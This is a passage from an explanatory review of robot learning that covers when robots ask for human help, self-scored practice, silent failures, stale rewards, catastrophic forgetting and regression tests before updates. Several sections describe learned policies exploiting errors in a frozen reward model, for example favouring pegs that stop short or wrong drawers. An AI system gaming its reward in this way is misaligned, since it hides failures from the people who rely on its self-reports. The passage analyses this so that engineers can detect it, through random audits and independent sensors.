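The program measures each trend by the rank correlation between score and time, $\rho^s_t$ for the short window and $\rho^l_t$ for the long one. With $\Delta_t$ for the size of the drop, it asks for help when

$$\bigl(\rho^s_t<-0.9\ \text{ and }\ \Delta_t\ge0.05\bigr)\quad\text{or}\quad\rho^l_t<0.$$

The minimum drop is necessary because a rank correlation does not measure the size of changes, so a long series of tiny decreases would otherwise set off an alarm. After a request, a person controls the robot for the rest of the attempt, and the policy then trains on the corrections. Robometer's weights and the thresholds never change.

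On four simulated tasks, the best settings reached a *balanced accuracy* of at least 0.96. This is the average of the share of failed attempts that triggered a request and the share of successful attempts that didn't. Higher accuracy required waiting longer before asking. On one task, reaching 0.80 meant waiting for an average of 18 per cent of the time limit, and reaching 0.95 meant waiting for 39 per cent.

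Settings tuned on one task did not transfer reliably to others. Settings tuned on three tasks usually did, although in one case they lowered accuracy on a new task by 11 percentage points. Li and colleagues then took settings tuned on four simulated tasks and used them unchanged on a real arm. The table gives success rates without help, before training and after two rounds of corrections.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
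|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Marker into cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Bread into bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each method was tested 20 times on each of the four tasks. Reward-DAgger succeeded in 51 of its 80 attempts, compared with 42 for ThriftyDAgger and 44 for Diff-DAgger. This lead is encouraging but could be due to chance.

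The study also measured *return on human effort*, the success rate with help available divided by $1+h$, where $h$ is the share of attempts in which the person steps in. Reward-DAgger scored between 0.59 and 0.77 after the second round, and ThriftyDAgger between 0.42 and 0.56. A robot that always succeeds but needs rescuing in half its attempts scores 0.67, the same as one that succeeds 67 per cent of the time without help. The first robot would be better in a factory where failures break parts. For the real arm, an annotator only judged whether each situation was still recoverable when the robot asked for help, and the calculation counted every recoverable situation as a success, although some actual rescues might have failed.

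### Asking only when help will help

Even a stuck robot shouldn't ask for help if the person can't improve the situation. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy that takes this into account. Their robot explores unfamiliar terrain, and a person can help by marking a point on its map for it to walk to.

The policy learned from 134 recorded episodes in simulation. Its network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after help. With the trained policy, the robot asked for help mostly when the network predicted little progress alone, and in those situations it asked more often when the network predicted a lot of progress after help.

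The reward for this policy has an odd feature. A request that leads to help and then to progress earns

$$1+\frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the newly explored area. That is at least 6 points even for a tiny gain, while a step of progress without help earns 1. The formula never subtracts what the robot would have achieved alone, so it could reward unnecessary requests. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by replaying 40 situations in simulation with and without help. With help, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average, so the assistance made a real difference.

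Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while checking photographs of objects it had found. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. The simple rule in the table asked for help when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

| | No requests | Simple rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
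| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, NASA-TLX, on which lower is better. Workload was highest without requests, because people had to keep checking on the robot themselves. Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Most participants were novices, so the results may not apply to experienced operators.

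The method also requires a robot that can measure its own success. The explored area is on its map, so the program can calculate whether help led to progress. A robot that inserts pegs would first need labels to learn which requests had helped.

### Busy operators and late requests

Unnecessary requests also delay the necessary ones. Suppose each robot in a fleet asks for help three times an hour and each request takes the operator two minutes on average. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, a request waits about 2 minutes with five robots, 8 minutes with eight and 18 minutes with nine. With ten robots, the operator has no spare time. Real waits would be somewhat shorter because a robot that is waiting makes no new requests, but they would still rise steeply as the operator nears full capacity.

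The simulated users in Jiang and colleagues' training environment responded immediately, but real operators may respond late or not at all. A policy trained on immediate responses may therefore ask too late. Reward-DAgger can also ask too late, because it reacts only after the score has dropped or stalled. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can repeat failed grasps for several seconds before requesting feedback, which limits the method's use in high-risk settings. A late request is acceptable when the robot keeps missing a block, but not when it is tipping a cup of hot coffee. For the coffee, an engineer should choose a more sensitive trigger and accept more false alarms.

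### The robot that never asks

Silent failures may trigger no request. If a peg stops a millimetre short and the gripper hides the gap, the policy's confidence may be high, the progress score may rise smoothly to the end, and the robot will move on to the next part. A frozen reward model can also be wrong about things in plain view. Robometer, for example, could barely distinguish which of two drawers a robot had opened. Reward-DAgger does not train the policy to raise Robometer's score, so the policy isn't directly rewarded for exploiting such errors. But an attempt that Robometer wrongly scores as a success never leads to a correction, so the policy doesn't learn from the failure.

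Random checks can find these failures because they don't depend on the robot's confidence. Suppose 2 per cent of the attempts a robot accepts as successes are failures. If a person inspects 50 accepted attempts at random, the probability that she finds no failure is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent. To reduce that probability to 5 per cent, she has to inspect about 150. Finding no failures in a few checks is therefore weak evidence that the robot has no silent failures.

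Some checks should also go to situations that nobody has labelled. Monitored MBIE-EB does this by counting only the rewards it has observed, so a thousand unlabelled attempts leave the count at zero. An engineer could keep a similar count of labels for each connector type and each camera position, and request a check wherever the count is low, even if the robot is confident.

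## Continuing to learn between human labels

Even a robot that asks for feedback at the right moments works without it most of the time. If a person labels one attempt in fifty, a program must score the other 49 for the robot to learn which of them to repeat. Those scores may contain errors that nobody corrects for weeks.

### What counts as continual learning

*Continual learning* means that a system keeps making lasting changes to itself from a stream of new experience, with no planned end. In a single round of fine-tuning, by contrast, engineers train a pretrained policy on a fixed set of recordings, install the result and stop. Adaptation within one episode changes the robot's behaviour only until the episode ends. For example, a robot may feel a peg catch on the left and shift it to the right, but have to rediscover this correction with every new peg.

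*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha et al., 2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, distinguishes two loops. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts with a fixed policy. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, a program uses the collected experience to update the policy, perception, memory, planning or the robot's model of its own body. For example, a belief about which mug a user wants right now belongs to the fast loop, while a stored record that she takes the blue one on workdays belongs to the slow loop.

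"Continual" can also describe a problem. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) adopt a 2023 definition under which a reinforcement learning problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. Inserting one kind of peg into a socket that never wears is not continual under this definition, no matter how often engineers update the policy.

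### Scoring practice by the steps that remain

Demonstrations contain a free source of labels, because a program can count how many steps each moment is from the end of the recording. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a vision-language model to imitate the demonstrators' actions and also to predict this count. If $d(o,g)$ is the expected number of steps left to reach goal $g$ after observation $o$, the reward is the fall in the prediction:

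$$r_t=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g).$$

The robot's reward is the amount by which the model's prediction falls. Lowering the prediction from 30 to 28 earns 2 points, while dropping the peg and raising it from 5 to 40 loses 35. An attempt counts as a success once the prediction falls below a small threshold. A frozen copy of the model provides the reward and the success check while another copy is trained through practice.

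If later rewards counted in full, the return would depend only on the first and last predictions, so a slow success would score as well as a fast one. Ghasemipour and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, which favours speed. With this discount, lowering the prediction from 20 to 0 gives a return of 8.8 over 20 equal steps and 13.0 over ten.

The reward also keeps the robot near situations the demonstrators could handle. Let $V^\mu=-d$, which is the demonstrators' value under a reward that charges one point per step until the goal. Then

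$$r_t=(1-\gamma)\,V^\mu(o_{t+1})+\bigl[\gamma V^\mu(o_{t+1})-V^\mu(o_t)\bigr].$$

The bracket is a *shaping* term, a bonus that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The first term is higher in states from which the demonstrators would finish soon. The policy can therefore become faster than the people it learned from, but it gets less reward for entering states they handled badly.

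### What practice without labels achieved

The tests on real robots used arms that push objects around a board.

| Task | Robots per attendant | Practice time | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push one block to another | 3 or 4 | About 20 hours | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Push a banana to a named place | 2 | About 8 hours | 63% | 85% |

The attendant gave no labels, only putting back fallen blocks and reshuffling boards that had gone several minutes without a reset. For the block task, practice added about 3 per cent to the number of recorded episodes. Even so, a policy that started from a fifth of the demonstrations ended up performing much better than one that imitated four fifths of them. The banana was new to both the policy and the reward model. It tends to spin when pushed off-centre, and the robot learned to push its middle or tips.

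These gains are large for so little human effort, and the underlying model is old by now, since the experiments ended in April 2024. But the real-robot success rates come from the practice runs, in which the model's own check determined when an attempt had succeeded. If the published rates also rely on that check, they count any silent failures as successes. This matters less for blocks on a flat board, where the camera shows the result, than for a peg in a socket.

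Ghasemipour and colleagues faced the harder case in simulation, where their cameras could not show whether a peg had reached the end of its socket. They therefore added a small bonus to the reward whenever the simulator's success condition was met. A real robot would need another source for that bonus. The researchers built a physical copy of the task but did not complete the practice experiment on it.

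They also found that success can peak and then fall as practice continues, and they suspect that the policy over-optimises the reward. To stop at the peak, an engineer has to measure success by some means other than the reward.

### How silent failures survive self-scored practice

A simpler form of self-scored practice keeps the attempts that pass the robot's check and trains the next policy to imitate them. Suppose that at first 50 per cent of attempts succeed, 10 per cent fail silently and 40 per cent fail visibly. The check accepts 95 per cent of the successes, all of the silent failures and none of the visible ones. From 100 attempts, the robot keeps 47.5 successes and 10 silent failures. If the next policy reproduces the kept attempts in the same proportions, the share of silent failures becomes

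$$\frac{10}{47.5+10}\approx17.4\%.$$

| Round of training | Success | Silent failure | Visible failure | Accepted by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 82.6% | 17.4% | 0% | 95.9% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 18.1% | 0% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 96.3% |

The first round is a real improvement because it removes every visible failure. Each later round discards 5 per cent of the successes and no silent failures, so the ratio of silent failures to successes grows by a factor of $1/0.95$. By round ten the robot succeeds less often than after round one, but its own records show a slight improvement.

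Real policies don't copy their training data exactly, and some of the new mistakes they make are visible. Engineers also usually mix in the original demonstrations, which dilutes the silent failures. If only worn sockets lead to silent failures, training on the kept attempts won't make the robot encounter worn sockets more often. A policy trained on a reward could do worse than the model predicts. If stopping a millimetre short satisfies the check sooner than seating the peg, silent failures score higher, and training favours them as it favoured wrong-drawer openings. A policy might also generalise from the successful majority and fail silently less often, but engineers couldn't tell that from the robot's records either.

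The check gives the same result for a silent failure as for a success, so a training rule based on this result alone can favour one over the other only by accident. Retraining the check on its own results would train it to reproduce them. Removing silent failures reliably requires evidence that the check doesn't use.

One source is an audit, in which a person inspects a random share $a$ of the accepted attempts and throws out the failures she finds. The ratio of silent failures to successes changes by a factor of $(1-a)/0.95$ per round, so it falls if she inspects more than 5 per cent. If she inspects 20 per cent, silent failures drop to 3.5 per cent of attempts after ten rounds. A new sensor can work faster. If a force sensor catches nine in ten silent failures, their share drops to 2.1 per cent after one round and 0.2 per cent after two. But if the remaining tenth are of a kind that the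 sensor always misses, their share will stay near 2 per cent, growing slowly as before.

### Three ways a reward goes stale

A reward that is accurate at installation may become inaccurate later, because the relation between the state and the images changes when a supplier changes the colour of a connector or somebody knocks the camera. The banana experiment suggests that a pretrained reward model can handle some new objects, but it may not handle the next one. An engineer can test for this kind of change by placing a seated peg and an unseated peg in front of the camera each morning and comparing their scores with the previous day's.

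A changed policy can also make the reward stale. Besides learning to exploit a reward's errors, it can outgrow what the reward model learned from demonstrators. Suppose they took a long time to recover whenever a peg tilted, so the prediction jumps from 20 to 50 steps when the robot tilts one. The robot has since learned to tilt the peg against the rim on purpose and slide it in within five more steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal progress in those five steps, this route earns

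$$-30+10\,(0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+0.9^4+0.9^5)\approx6.9,$$

less than the 8.8 points for the old route, although it takes 6 steps instead of 20. The frozen reward now holds the robot back.

Retraining the reward model on the robot's recent attempts would fix this, and Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest labelling those attempts for this purpose. However, if the robot's own check supplies the labels, a peg that stopped short is labelled as having zero steps to go, and the new reward model learns to treat the task as finished.

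The user's preferences may also change. A woman who kept her cups on the top shelf may want them lower down after a shoulder injury. If she asks for the lower shelf, a reward model that takes the instruction as input can score the new task. But if she has only become less tolerant of cups left near the edge, a model trained on her old labels will keep giving full reward to placements she now dislikes. No equivalent of the morning test with known pegs can detect this change, because the cameras and the robot work as before, so she has to say that her standards have changed or the robot has to ask.

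### Forgetting old skills

Continual learning can also make the robot worse at tasks it already does well. Training a network on a new task changes weights that older tasks use, and nothing in the new data penalises the resulting loss of performance. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*.

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured continual learning on real robots. They taught a pretrained model five one-arm tasks in sequence, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel, and separately five two-arm tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100 at the end of training.

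| Training | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All five tasks mixed together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another, new data only | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with some old data | 97.2 | 97.2 |

When training used only new data, the average score on the first four one-arm skills fell from 99 points just after training to 18 at the end. The score for hanging a cup on a rack fell to zero.

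The remedy in the last row is *experience replay*, which mixes stored recordings of old tasks into later training. For the one-arm tasks, the program stored 100 old demonstrations, split equally among the tasks learned so far, and drew one training batch in five from them. Ten stored demonstrations were nearly enough. When only one batch in twenty came from the store, performance on the older skills fell by 21 points on average. Drawing half the batches from the store protected those skills but made new tasks harder to learn.

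When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks, the standard replay mixture no longer preserved the two-arm skills, because training on a one-arm task suppresses the outputs for the idle arm. They raised the share of replayed batches to 30 per cent and sampled two-arm recordings twice as often. Performance on old skills then fell by only 2.7 points on average over a sequence of ten tasks.

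These scores include partial credit, so 97.2 isn't a success rate. A robot that picks up a cup, brings it to the rack and tries to hang it scores 75 even if the cup falls. The study lists a single random seed. It used imitation learning, so it doesn't measure forgetting under a self-scored reward.

Simulation results are more hopeful when the model can replay old data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pretrained models forgot almost nothing when they replayed a fifth of the old data, whereas small models trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 percentage points of success. Without replay, the large models lost 56 to 76 points, and a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks barely helped. Lost skills returned after a few steps of further training, which suggests that much of the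 knowledge was still in the network. An engineer who notices the loss and still has suitable data could restore the skill this way, but the robot fails at the task until then.

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations understate forgetting because the simulated tasks resemble one another and may already be in the pretraining data. Some simulation studies also use data from all the tasks in advance to scale the robot's movements, which a deployed robot can't do. These are good reasons for caution, but the main finding is consistent across the results: forgetting is severe without replay and mild with it.

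Engineers can also freeze the original weights $W_0$ and train a small addition:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix and the inner dimension of $B$ and $A$ is 8, the addition has 32,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4 million in $W_0$. Removing the addition restores the original matrix exactly. With a separate addition for each task, a new skill can't overwrite an old one, but the robot must choose the right addition, and practice on one task no longer improves the others. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) combines small additions of this kind with reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts. Zhu and colleagues cite it as overcoming catastrophic forgetting, but only in simulation.

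Nguyen and colleagues argue that a robot in a changing environment needs to forget some things. If old recordings show cups going onto the top shelf but the woman now wants them lower down, replaying those recordings works against her current preference. The old data therefore needs revising along with the reward.

### Testing an update before release

Any update may damage an old skill, so a regression test runs the new policy on old tasks before deployment. Each skill needs its own threshold, because an average loss of 2.7 points over nine older skills could mean that each got slightly worse, or that one lost 24 points and the rest lost nothing.

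Such a test can take hundreds of trials. Suppose an old skill succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and a bad update would lower that to 80 per cent. If engineers run 20 trials and release the update when at most two fail, they will block 8 per cent of harmless updates and release 21 per cent of bad ones. If they run 50 trials and allow at most five failures, both error rates fall below 5 per cent. Testing ten skills this way takes 500 trials, or more than eight hours at a minute each. Someone also has to judge the trials without relying on the robot's own check, or this test will miss silent failures too.

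Nguyen and colleagues describe such a gate as a condition on the slow loop that lets a proposed update take effect only if it stays within a permitted region. They propose tracking a *safety-regression rate* throughout the robot's working life. According to their survey, existing systems don't explicitly prevent an update from removing a safety-critical skill. They also find that *world models*, learned simulators that predict an action's effects, are gradually replacing people in checking updates. This could reduce the eight hours of trials, but a simulator that doesn't model the peg's last millimetre can't test for it.

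### Should a deployed robot ever stop learning?

In June 2026, Behdin and colleagues argued that freezing a policy after training is usually a mistake if the deployed system still receives a reward. They list four sources of change: the system's own actions, its surroundings, people's goals, and situations that training never covered. A frozen policy gets worse until somebody notices and retrains it, then starts getting worse again. Even an industrial arm that repeats one movement drifts as its joints wear.

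The paper's best evidence comes from software. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, retrains on users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. Its new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its matching system learn from the outcomes of its own decisions, and gained over $30 million a year. In both cases, the system quickly records a response to each decision, and a bad decision does little harm. For physical wear, the paper offers a simulated pendulum with a rusting joint, on which a frozen policy failed but one that kept learning still worked.

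The case for frozen policies with periodic updates is that engineers can test each version before deploying it and return to the last good one. This limits the damage an error in the reward can do before a person looks at the results. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't safe either, because conditions have changed since it was tested. They accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way of learning continually, but object that people decide when it happens, instead of the system. Cursor's two-hour cycle is a very fast form of periodic updating, so much of the dispute is about how often to update and who decides.

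The answer depends on the speed of change and the cost of testing. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts a week and loses one percentage point of success each week after an update. An update restores its performance but takes 500 test attempts, during which the robot does no useful work. With $n$ weeks between updates, the weekly loss is about

$$5n+\frac{500}{n},$$

which is lowest at $n=10$. Sixteen robots that share one policy also share the cost of the test, and should update every two and a half weeks. This calculation assumes slow, steady decline. If a new connector arrives on Monday and half the insertions fail, the robot should stop and ask for help instead of waiting for the next update.

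Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems whose reward "exists and can be trusted". They give the counterexample of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has plenty of instruments in the factory but gets only sporadic feedback in a home. The claim also excludes a robot that can't tell a seated peg from an unseated one. Tested periodic updates are the better default for such a robot, because unsupervised learning would keep training it on failures that pass its check.

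A single robot can use both approaches. Joint sensors directly measure how far a worn arm misses the position it was told to reach, so a program can safely correct for wear every minute, within fixed limits. The insertion skill can stay frozen while a copy trains on the day's attempts, and the copy replaces the original only after someone has tested the pegs by pulling on them.
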